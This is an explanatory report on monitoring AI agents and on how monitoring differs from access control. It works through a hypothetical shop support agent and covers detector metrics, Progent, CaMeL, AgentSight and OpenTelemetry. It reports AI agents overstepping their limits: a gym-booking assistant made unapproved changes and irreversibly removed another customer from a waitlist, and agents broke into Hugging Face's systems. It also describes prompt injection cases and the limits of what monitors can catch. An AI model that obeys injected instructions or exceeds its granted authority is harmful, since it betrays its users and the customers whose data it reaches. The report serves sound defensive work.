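# Telling normal from suspicious AI agent behaviour through monitoring, and how visibility differs from access control

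## Basic terms of agent security and monitoring

Organisations increasingly give AI models tasks to carry out as well as questions to answer. A model with access to a company's email, files or customer database can complete a task of many steps with little supervision, so a mistake or an attack can do damage before anyone looks at the output. Organisations guard against this with access control and monitoring. Access control is the set of rules that determine, before an action happens, whether a given identity may take it. Monitoring means recording what the model does and searching the records for activity that a person should review. Most monitoring terms come from older computer security, where the subjects were people and ordinary programs, and some of them fit AI models awkwardly.

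### Agents and tool calls

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions with software tools. *Building effective agents* (December 2024), by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes agents, where the model chooses the steps, from workflows, where the model works through steps whose order programmers have fixed in code. According to the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agent system consists of at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to its tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

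The model only produces output, so to act it has to make a tool call, which is a single request to a tool, such as one to read a file, query a database or send an email. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request with the tool's name and the details the tool needs, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model. That software usually belongs to the organisation that deployed the agent, so the organisation can record or refuse each request before the operation runs. For a few tools, including web search, the model's provider runs the operation on its own servers, and the organisation normally learns of the call only after it has finished.

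Customer support is a common use for agents. Anthropic calls it a natural fit, and the sample tools in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, include one that opens a customer's account details and one that issues refunds. Suppose that an online shop runs a modest agent of this sort, with three tools:

- a ticket reader, which opens any message in the support queue;
- a record lookup, which returns the name, contact details and order history of one customer per call, for any customer of the shop;
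- a reply tool, which sends an email from the shop's support address to whatever address the agent supplies.

The agent may read customer records but not change them. It has no tool for refunds or deletions, which staff handle. The support staff are its users. They write its standing instructions and can give it extra tasks. Customers are outsiders whose messages it reads. The lookup tool covers every customer because any of them might write in, and the reply tool accepts any address because people often write from an address the shop does not have on file. These are ordinary design choices, but they let the agent do much more than answer the current ticket.

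*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the body that sets internet standards, divides an agent's run into six steps. For example, when a customer asks where a parcel is, the ticketing system hands the agent a new ticket (step 1). The agent's software sends the model everything relevant so far: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the ticket number (step 2). The model returns a tool call to open the ticket (step 3), the software passes the call to the ticket reader (step 4), and the ticket reader returns the ticket's text (step 5). Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, once to look up the customer's order and once to email the answer. When nothing remains to do, the agent reports back to the ticketing system and the run ends (step 6).

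Nobody writes that sequence down beforehand. A customer with two accounts might need two lookups and a follow-up question, while an angry one might need only a reply. OpenAI notes that by default the model determines when to use tools and how many, although developers can force a particular tool or narrow the choice. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives an example of a plan that changes midway. An agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap. The agent hasn't been given the cap, so it asks the user whether it should fetch the company's expense policy. With the user's consent, it reads the policy and adjusts its plan to follow the rules, so a log of the run would include a document that no one had mentioned at the start.

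The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions. It attributes this to randomness in how the model generates output, differences in the rest of the model's context, and changes in its environment. Someone monitoring an agent therefore has no fixed sequence of actions to compare its behaviour against, even when the task is repeated.

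### Identities and credentials

An agent's query reaches a customer database in much the same form as an employee's, and the database checks the credential that comes with it. A credential is anything that proves an identity to a computer system, such as a password, a secret key, or a token (a string of characters that grants access, often for a limited time). Checking the credential is called authentication, and deciding what that identity may do is called authorisation.

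Agents get their credentials in several ways. An agent may use the login of the person who started it, a service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person), or a token that passes on part of a user's authority. Kasselman and colleagues note that an agent can act for a user, for another system or on its own behalf. When it acts for another party, they want the audit trail to include both that party and the agent.

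The account an agent uses determines whose name appears in the logs. If a support agent uses the login of an employee called Maria, the database log will list Maria as having made several hundred lookups that were actually the agent's. If the agent uses a service account, the log will identify the agent but not the employee who gave it the job. If three agents share one account, an investigator cannot tell from the account name which of them acted.

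Static keys, fixed secrets that a program presents with each request, are worse still. Kasselman and colleagues call them an "antipattern" for agent identity because anyone who holds the key can use it, the key does not identify its holder, and it tends to stay valid for a long time. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that criminals can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among agents or protect poorly. It also describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to this agent inherits its privileges and can approve payments. Because the payments go through under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection takes longer. A name in a log is therefore good evidence of which credential somebody used, but much weaker evidence of who used it.

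Existing identity systems are built for long-lived human accounts, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), whereas agents may exist only briefly and act for many users at once. The coalition recommends giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to work out how access systems could distinguish agents from people, and how to tie each logged action to the agent that took it. The draft consists largely of open questions, including how to apply least privilege (granting an identity only the permissions its task needs) when nobody can fully predict what the task will need. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge of the project, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" on its web page, *Software and SI Agent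 Identity and Authorization*. For now, analysts have to work out what the names in the logs refer to separately for each agent.

### Logs, alerts and the people who read them

Computer systems write logs, which list events with the time, the account and the action. In larger organisations, the logs are read by a security operations centre, the team that receives and investigates the organisation's security alerts. The team gathers logs from many systems in one place because an attack that starts in an email account may end in a database. No one can read all the logs, so software checks them first.

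An alert is a notice that a detection rule or a model has flagged some activity. A rule can be as simple as "more than fifty record lookups in ten minutes". Other detectors compare new activity with a baseline, a description of normal activity, and flag anomalies, which are departures from it. An anomaly can be harmless. For example, the support agent's lookups will jump the morning after a warehouse fire, when many customers ask about their orders.

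Analysts then carry out triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to close, follow up or pass to a more senior person. Closing an alert may take a minute if the explanation is obvious. For a serious alert, an analyst may have to read through the agent's whole run, question the employee who started it and revoke a credential.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends detecting suspicious agent behaviour with rules or behavioural baselines that can raise an alert or pause the agent. It also recommends audits that combine automated log analysis with human review. Its July 2026 notice adds that organisations may want live monitoring and a way to interrupt an agent during a task (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Organisations need the interrupt because an agent can make another hundred tool calls while an alert about the first one waits in a queue.

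### How to score a detector

Any detector, whether a one-line rule or a second AI model, either flags an activity or does not. The activity itself is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity is harmful | True positive (a catch) | False negative (a miss) |
| Activity is harmless | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative (rightly left alone) |

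The table gives three measures. The detection rate is the share of harmful activity that the detector flags, or catches divided by catches plus misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags, or false alarms divided by all harmless activity. Precision is the share of alerts that are about harmful activity, or catches divided by all alerts.

Suppose a tester runs a detector over 100 harmful and 100 harmless runs of the support agent, and it flags 80 of the harmful runs and 10 of the harmless ones. The detection rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%. Precision is 80 out of 90 flagged runs, or about 89%. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate and take a false positive rate of 10% to mean that one alert in ten is false. The detection rate is calculated only from harmful runs and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, but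 precision uses both and so depends on how common harmful activity is. Outside a test, far fewer than half of all runs are harmful, so precision is lower.

A false positive rate can be measured per tool call or per run, and the two are not comparable. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls and its errors are independent of each other, a run of twenty harmless calls has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

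An organisation can estimate precision by investigating its own alerts and counting how many were real. It cannot estimate the detection rate that way, because missed activity produces no alert. Detection rates therefore come mostly from tests in which somebody has planted a known amount of harmful activity.

### Three kinds of trouble

"Harmful" covers different situations. NIST sorts the risks specific to agents by the state of the model: attacks through the data it reads or was trained on, backdoors planted in it, and harm from a model that nobody has compromised. For everyday monitoring, it is more useful to sort actions by whether an outsider, the user, or no one intended them.

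An outsider can take over an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent has to process so that it follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The support agent faces this risk every day because its job is to read messages from strangers. A ticket could contain a request, addressed to the agent rather than the staff, for other customers' contact details. Outsiders can also get in through a connected component. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling tool attached to a support-ticket agent, uses the agent to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

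An agent's own user can misuse it without any such trick. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad rights to write and delete files. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs alone. At the online shop, an employee might ask the support agent for the home address of a former partner who is a customer.

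The remaining kind of trouble is an agent that oversteps, which means that while pursuing the task it was given, it does something its user never approved and would not have wanted. A real case came to light in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), drawing on a report by ABC News, described an AI assistant whose user wanted it to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo that. There was no attacker, and by this account the user had not asked for any of it. The agency classes the behaviour as specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The support agent could overstep less noticeably. Asked to find a missing parcel, it might look up everyone on the customer's street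 and reply with the name of the neighbour who had a delivery that day.

Each kind of trouble needs a different response. After a takeover, the team has to shut out the attacker and replace any credential the attacker could have used. Managers, and perhaps lawyers, deal with an employee's misuse. When an agent oversteps, somebody has to rewrite its instructions or reduce its permissions. Yet all three can leave the same two entries in the shop's logs, a lookup of a customer's record and an email to an address not on file. A legitimate reply to a customer who wrote from a work account can leave them too. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to see what the agent read before the lookup and who wrote it.

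## What access control decides and what visibility adds

The shop's customer database has none of that context when a lookup arrives. It receives a credential and a request, and software has to allow or refuse the request before the database returns anything. Access control consists of these decisions. They prevent much harm, but each usually covers a single request, and an agent can do serious damage using only requests that the rules allow.

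### How an access decision works

Every access decision concerns an identity, an operation and a resource. Suppose the support agent requests to read the record of customer 1182. A checkpoint in front of the database identifies the agent's account from its credential and checks the request against the rules for that account. The rules allow the support agent to read customer records, so the checkpoint passes the request on. If the agent had tried to delete the record, the checkpoint would have returned an error and left the database unchanged.

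The classic account of such a checkpoint comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, concluded that existing systems offered no adequate defence against a malicious user who could write programs on them. The study proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, another program or a device. The monitor verifies that the user behind the program has authority for that item and for that kind of access, since someone may be entitled to read a file but not to change it. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

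- nobody can tamper with it;
- it checks every program, including the operating system itself;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test it.

These requirements explain why an instruction in an agent's prompt is not access control. The shop could tell its support agent never to email one customer's details to another, and the agent would probably comply most of the time. But a malicious ticket might cause it to disobey, and nobody can analyse a large language model thoroughly enough to rule that out. The check has to sit in ordinary software outside the model and cover every route to the data. A careful check in the record lookup tool achieves little if the agent can also query the database directly from a command line.

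In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. "Complete mediation", a general form of Anderson's second requirement, means checking every access to every object. "Fail-safe defaults" means refusing any access that no rule allows. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because a missing permission stops legitimate work and the user soon complains, while a missing prohibition disrupts nothing and may go unnoticed for years.

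Least privilege is another of the eight principles. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They added that when few programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit after someone misuses it.

### Controls for agents

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that systems should authorise each tool call separately, because a broad credential issued at the start of a run contains too little information about any one action. In practice, organisations combine several kinds of control, most of them coarser than per-call authorisation.

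The simplest form of access control is a tool allowlist, which names the tools an agent may call. The support agent has three tools, none of which issues refunds, so it cannot issue one whatever a ticket contains. But this kind of allowlist doesn't cover the details of a call, so an agent that can use the reply tool to answer the customer can also use it to write to a stranger.

A credential can limit what a tool can reach and for how long. The shop could issue a token for each ticket that covers one customer's record and expires when the ticket closes. *CreepScope* (2026) is a study of what happens when permissions outlast the step that needed them. A later call that is mistaken or prompted by hidden instructions can then use the leftover permission. Predicting what a task will need is difficult, and according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the estimate can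 be too narrow or too broad. The paper also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. An organisation therefore can't rely on agents to use only the permissions they need.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent's programs can use only certain files and devices. Network limits, often used with it, restrict which addresses those programs can contact. Both are useful for coding agents, which run programs that nobody has reviewed. But they control resources more than actions. *ActPlane* (2026) criticises sandboxes for this and for relying on rules fixed in advance. Network limits would do little for the online shop, because the support agent's emails leave through the shop's own mail server, which must be able to reach any address.

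Another option is a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that checks every call. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes one in which the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, so the agent cannot impersonate another. An agent's rules can narrow what the data's owner allows but not widen it. If the proxy cannot load or evaluate the rules, it refuses the call.

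### Progent: a policy for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, went further and built a system that writes a separate policy for every task. It works in three stages:

1. Before the run, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call, such as the recipient of a message.
2. Ordinary software compares every tool call with the rules, taking prohibitions before permissions. It blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent to continue with the user's task in another way.
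3. When a tool result contains new information, the language model may propose a revised policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then compares the two versions.

A new policy takes effect automatically only when the current policy already allows every call the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen beforehand.

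Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to work through a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail to the chat service Slack, so the agent needs more tools, and someone approves expanding the policy. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks that call, and the agent then posts the summary.

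The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with hidden instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second set of tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, when there was no attack, the agent completed slightly fewer AgentDojo tasks with Progent (76.3%) than without it (79.4%). Under attack, completion rose from 54.0% without Progent to 61.3% with it, probably because an agent blocked from pursuing the attacker's task returns to the user's.

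Those results assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When Shi and colleagues had a person review the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. An earlier defence, a plain allowlist that picked tools for each task but ignored the details of calls, let more attacks through and prevented more tasks from being completed, because it could only block a tool entirely or allow any use of it.

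Progent assumes that the user is honest. If an employee asked the support agent for a former partner's home address, the language model would presumably write a policy that allows the lookup. Progent also does not address attacks that need only the permissions the task needs, and the researchers left two such attacks out of their tests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Even the checkpoint described in *Agenra* (2026), which has a mathematically proved core, cannot enforce a rule that somebody forgot to include.

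### Harm from permitted steps

Suppose the support agent opens a ticket, looks up 4,000 customers one after another and emails the results to an address in the ticket. The checkpoint makes 4,002 decisions, one for the ticket, 4,000 for the lookups and one for the email. It allows every action, correctly under the shop's rules.

In an example from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent retrieves a confidential quarterly document, summarises it, drafts a message and sends it to someone outside the company. The agent has permission for each step, so no check on individual calls can detect the leak. *ChainCaps* (2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for cases where restricted data passes through a chain of allowed calls and ends up somewhere it should not be.

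The harmful action may even be of the same type as the legitimate one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a test that simulated the worst case for the model's behaviour by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly. The enforcement system stopped all but 18 of 609 attacks. In 14 of the 18, the attack used the same type of action as the task, so the system could not distinguish them. One of these altered a scheduled bank transaction during a task that itself called for a change. The other four attacks succeeded because the policy lacked a rule about a particular combination of actions.

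A record of the whole run makes the theft at the shop obvious, because an analyst who sees 4,000 lookups under a single ticket can tell that something is wrong even without a rule against it. A smaller theft is harder to spot. Three lookups and an email might be a leak or a family with three accounts, and the analyst would have to read the ticket to find out.

### The confused deputy

A checkpoint can also go wrong because it identifies the program making a request but not the user the program is acting for. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company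 had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given request. The company first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities, and the rules grew more complicated.

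Hardy preferred "capabilities", which are references to resources that also carry permission to use them. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output file. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to supply, so the mistake could not occur.

The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the shop's permission to read every customer record, and it acts on messages from people who don't have that permission. If a ticket causes it to look up another customer, the database receives a valid credential and returns the record. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text causes the agent to misuse its user's authority.

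Hardy's remedy partly applies to the agent. For each ticket, the ticketing system could give the agent a capability for the record of the customer who wrote it, and no general right to look people up. A request for a stranger's record would then fail. An honest request from a customer writing from an unfamiliar address would also fail until staff confirmed who they were. The agent's case is also worse than the compiler's because a language model takes in the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one body of text, while Hardy's compiler used its two authorities at separate, identifiable points in its code.

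### Rules that cover a whole run

One way to address harmful sequences of actions is for the checkpoint to keep a record of earlier actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes a rule that bars a session from sending anything to an external recipient once it has read confidential material. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar rule that blocks unauthorised network communication after a program has read sensitive local data, even if each action is acceptable alone.

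A rule like this would suit an agent that summarises internal documents. At the online shop it would block almost every reply, because the agent's job is to read a record and then write to someone outside the company. A cap on lookups would fit better. With a limit of five per ticket, stealing 4,000 records would take at least 800 tickets. But a business customer with eight accounts would also hit the cap, and a patient thief could still stay below it. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting what an agent can accumulate over many calls as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

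A system can also attach the restriction to the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this with two language models. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The other has no tools and extracts facts, such as a date or an address, from untrusted text. Software runs the program and tags each value with its origin and a list of who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a policy and allows or denies the call. A malicious message can change a value but cannot add a step to the program.

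At the shop, each customer's record could carry a tag listing that customer as the only permitted outside reader, and the reply tool would refuse to send 4,000 records to anyone. The rest of CaMeL's design fits the shop less well, because it works best when the user's request settles what the agent should do. In customer support, much of that information is in the ticket, which the planning model must not see. Shi and colleagues, whose own system competes with CaMeL, also object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal structure and reduces the number of tasks completed.

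Tags tend to spread because, under the strictest rules, any output that draws on sensitive data becomes sensitive too, as does everything that draws on that output. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in groups of agents that shared tasks of 20 tool calls. They counted the calls that were tagged as sensitive and so at risk of refusal. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, sending all messages through one central agent raised the tagged share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents slowed the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. The simulation used no language models, so it does not show how many tasks would fail. *Flowsh* (2026) notes that blocking without a way to request approval can stop agents from finishing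 harmless work.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Some of these difficulties are matters of principle. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules can be enforced by software that can only watch a program and stop it. Such a monitor can observe each step the program is about to take and record the earlier ones, but it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

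Let σ stand for a run, meaning a sequence of steps, and let p(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. **Each run counts by itself.** A system satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ it can produce.
2. **Later steps cannot repair a violation.** If p is false for an unfinished run, it is false for every continuation of that run.
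3. **A violation shows after a finite number of steps.** If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite opening part of σ.

Policies that meet these conditions are "safety properties", meaning they forbid some definite bad event. Access control is one, because the bad event is a forbidden operation. A rule about the order of steps can also be one. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, so the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. *ActPlane* gives the example of a rule that lets a coding agent save a change to a project's history only after the tests have passed.

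A ban on leaking information fails the first condition. A message reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, so checking for a leak requires comparing the actual run with runs that never took place. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading the secret, but this also stops harmless messages. Spreading labels have the same drawback.

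The rule that every ticket must eventually get an answer fails the third condition, because an answer could always still come. Adding a 24-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor halts the agent.

A monitor that sees only tool calls can enforce the cap on lookups, but it can't enforce a rule that the agent may look up customers only to help them. A helpful lookup and a prying one can be the same tool call, so any test based only on tool calls gives the same result for both. An investigator can later use other evidence, such as a conversation with the employee who asked for the lookup.

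### Access control and visibility compared

Visibility is the ability to know from records of an agent's activity what it is doing and has done. It differs from access control in its purpose and how it fails.

| | Access control | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | May this identity perform this operation on this resource? | What did the agent do, and should someone look into it? |
| Moment | Before the action | During the run or afterwards, sometimes weeks later |
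| Evidence used | The credential, the request and the rules; in some systems, earlier steps of the run | The whole run, other runs, records from other systems and people's accounts |
| Cost of an error | A wrong refusal stops legitimate work; a wrong approval lets harm through | A false alarm takes up an analyst's time; a miss leaves harm undiscovered |
| What happens on failure | If the system refuses by default, work stops and people notice; if it allows by default, the agent runs without limits | Work continues as usual, and nobody may notice the gap until they need the records |

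The last row shows why someone has to check regularly that log records are still arriving. A logging system can stop without prompting any complaints, whereas a broken checkpoint that refuses everything will bring them within minutes.

### Objections to relying on either one

A common objection to monitoring is that, without enforcement, it only records harm and does not prevent it. A log cannot recover the 4,000 records once they have reached a stranger. Saltzer and Schroeder had similar doubts about using records as a substitute for prevention. They observed that few computer systems did so, because an intruder who has broken the security may also be able to erase the evidence.

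They also gave an example of when a record does help. An army that knows the enemy has seen its battle plan can draw up a new one. Likewise, with a reliable record the shop can warn the 4,000 customers affected, replace the credential and change the rule that allowed the theft. Without one, it would have to warn every customer or none. Many harmful runs also take time. At one lookup per second, 4,000 lookups take more than an hour, so an alert after the fiftieth would arrive long before the agent sent the email.

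That defence of monitoring works only if somebody acts on the alert. Anderson's 1972 study made the same point. Besides the reference monitor, it planned research on "security surveillance", which would detect and record security events, trigger a response and report to the people in charge. It described the choice of response as a much neglected part of the subject.

The opposite complaint about access control is that correct permissions don't show how an agent behaves. The shop's list of permissions would look the same before and after the theft. *If Agents Were Angels* points out that even without an attacker, a cooperative agent can "wander beyond its assignment because the credential allows it".

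The complaint is accurate, but limits are valuable because they hold however an agent behaves. The support agent has no refund tool, so the shop does not need to detect attempts to trick it into paying refunds or have an analyst on duty to stop them. The limit also covers misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Tight permissions also make the records easier to interpret. If only one agent can look up customers, someone investigating a leak of customer data can start with that agent's runs. When an agent that has only ever answered tickets asks to delete a record, the checkpoint prevents the deletion, and the refused request gives an analyst good reason to read the run.

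Checkpoints can also fail. In the July 2026 incident that Gregory and colleagues mention, OpenAI agents exploited a vulnerability to get into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. A list of what the agents were allowed to do would not have revealed the intrusion.

### Monitors that can block an action

The distinction is less clear when a monitor can stop an action before it happens. Some organisations, for example, have a second AI model review an agent's tool calls before they run. In Schneider's classification, such a monitor can belong with reference monitors and firewalls, because all of them inspect the next step and can halt the run. Access control has also become more like monitoring. A rule that counts lookups needs a history of the run, and Progent can be set to refer a blocked call to the user for a decision.

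A fixed rule still produces the same decision for the same request every time, whereas a reviewing model makes an estimate, so somebody must measure its detection rate and false positive rate. Progent uses a language model to write its rules but ordinary software to decide on each call, so someone can at least read the rules and correct any errors in them.

Access control and monitoring also usually differ in their defaults. An access control system built on Saltzer and Schroeder's principles refuses any action that no rule allows, while a monitor normally lets through any action it does not flag. Staff complain when access control blocks a legitimate action that nobody foresaw, but a monitor may raise no alert when the agent does something unforeseen and harmful.

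A monitor also cannot block everything it can observe. Basin, Jugé and colleagues extended Schneider's analysis in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. An organisation that deploys an agent can normally observe, but not prevent, web searches that run on the model provider's servers.

Even where a monitor can block an action, the decision has to rest on the information available at that moment. Suppose a customer writes in three weeks later because a stranger has learned her new address. The lookup that revealed it may have looked ordinary and given no grounds for blocking it. If the shop has kept the records, an analyst can find every run that touched her account and read what the agent did next.

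## What is recorded about an agent's activity

Evidence about an agent's activity comes from five sources: the agent's own trace, a gateway in front of its tools, the operating system it runs on, identity and cloud logs, and network traffic. Each one records a different part of the same action. Which of these records exist depends on what the operator chose to store beforehand.

### One lookup in five records

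A customer writes to the online shop because a present she ordered for her brother has not arrived. The support agent reads the ticket, looks up her order, and then looks up her brother's account, number 1182, to check his address. An analyst might well want to examine that last lookup later, because a thief would also have the agent look up someone else's record.

A trace records, in order, the instructions, tool calls and results of one agent run and, where available, the model's written reasoning. In this example, it contains the ticket, the request for record 1182, the returned address, and perhaps a note from the model that the parcel went to the brother. The trace is the best source for understanding why the agent looked up the record. But the agent's own software writes the trace, so it contains only what the developers chose to record. If a bug in the lookup tool also saved a copy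 of the record to a shared folder, the trace would not show the copy.

A gateway, meaning a proxy that checks tool calls, can also log them. For this lookup, it records the agent's identity, the tool, the customer number, the time and the decision to allow the call. It also logs the calls it refuses, and it uses one format for all the shop's agents. If it stores tool results, the log also includes the ticket's text, which reached the agent through a tool. The gateway doesn't record the model's reasoning or any request that reaches the data by another route.

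The operating system can record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. In this case, it records that the agent's program connected to the database server at 10:42, but not the customer number, which was sent over the encrypted connection. These records add little for the support agent, which runs no programs of its own. They are much more useful for a coding agent, because a single command can start a dozen other programs, none of which makes a tool call.

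The shop's identity system logs that it issued a token to the agent's service account at 10:40, and the database logs that this account read record 1182 at 10:42, but neither log includes the ticket. The database logs the read whether or not the request went through the gateway, so a lookup that appears in its log but not in the gateway's either bypassed the gateway or arrived while the gateway's logging was down. Cloud providers keep similar logs for the storage and computing they rent out.

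Network equipment records that the server exchanged a few kilobytes with the database and, just before and after, with the model provider. Encryption hides the content, so these records are useless for judging a single lookup, but they cover every device on the network, including any that run agents the security team doesn't know about.

To use the sources together, an analyst has to match their entries. The time and the account name are enough when few runs are active. With forty active, however, several lookups may occur in the same second under the same account. The shop can tell them apart by giving each run an identifier and sending it with every request, so that the gateway and the database record it too. The operating system and the network equipment normally do not receive the identifier, so the analyst still has to match their entries by time.

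### Joining stated intention to system effect

The messages between an agent and its model show what the agent is trying to do, while the operating system records what its programs did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between the two a "semantic gap". In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to tidy up some code. While searching for documentation, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and adds a backdoor to the code. A monitor of tool calls records a successful request to run a script, and a system monitor records a command shell writing to a file. Both entries are accurate, but a run without the attack could produce the same entries.

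AgentSight records both an agent's exchanges with its model and its actions on the computer, from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One probe copies the messages between agent and model while the encryption library holds them as readable text. Another probe records each time the agent, or any program descended from it, starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection.

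Software then links the two streams by tracing which program launched which, back to the agent, by looking for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and by checking whether a filename, web address or command in the response reappears in the event. Finally, a second language model reads the joined record and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a coding agent that had to download and build a program. The program's instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the run a high attack score because the actions did not fit the stated task. In two other trials, AgentSight traced a research agent that kept repeating a failing web search and six coding agents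 that delayed each other by locking the same files. On three ordinary coding jobs, it slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%.

The trial provides good evidence for the joined record but little evidence about the detector, because the researchers tried only one attack and did not measure how often the second model flags harmless runs. Matching by time can also produce false links, although a shared filename makes a link far more credible. At the online shop, AgentSight would capture the agent's messages and its connection to the database, but not what the database did next, because the database runs on another machine.

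### The OpenTelemetry format

An analyst cannot search two agents' traces with one query if their suppliers name log fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for the records that software produces about its own operation. The basic unit is the span, which records one operation with a start time, an end time and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes an agent's trace in which an `invoke_agent` span covers the run and contains a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The run about the missing present would have four `execute_tool` spans (the ticket, two lookups and the reply) and five `chat` spans, because the model also produces a closing message.

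OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields. The main ones, as of spring 2026, are these:

| Field | Content | When software records it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The type of operation, such as `invoke_agent` | Always |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The supplier of the model | Always |
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `.name`, `.version` | Which agent ran | If available |
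| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session the run belongs to | If available |
| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | The model requested and the model that answered | If available |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `.output_tokens` | The amount of text the model read and wrote | Recommended |
| `error.type` | The kind of error | If the operation failed |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The standing instructions and the full text of messages | Only if someone switches it on |

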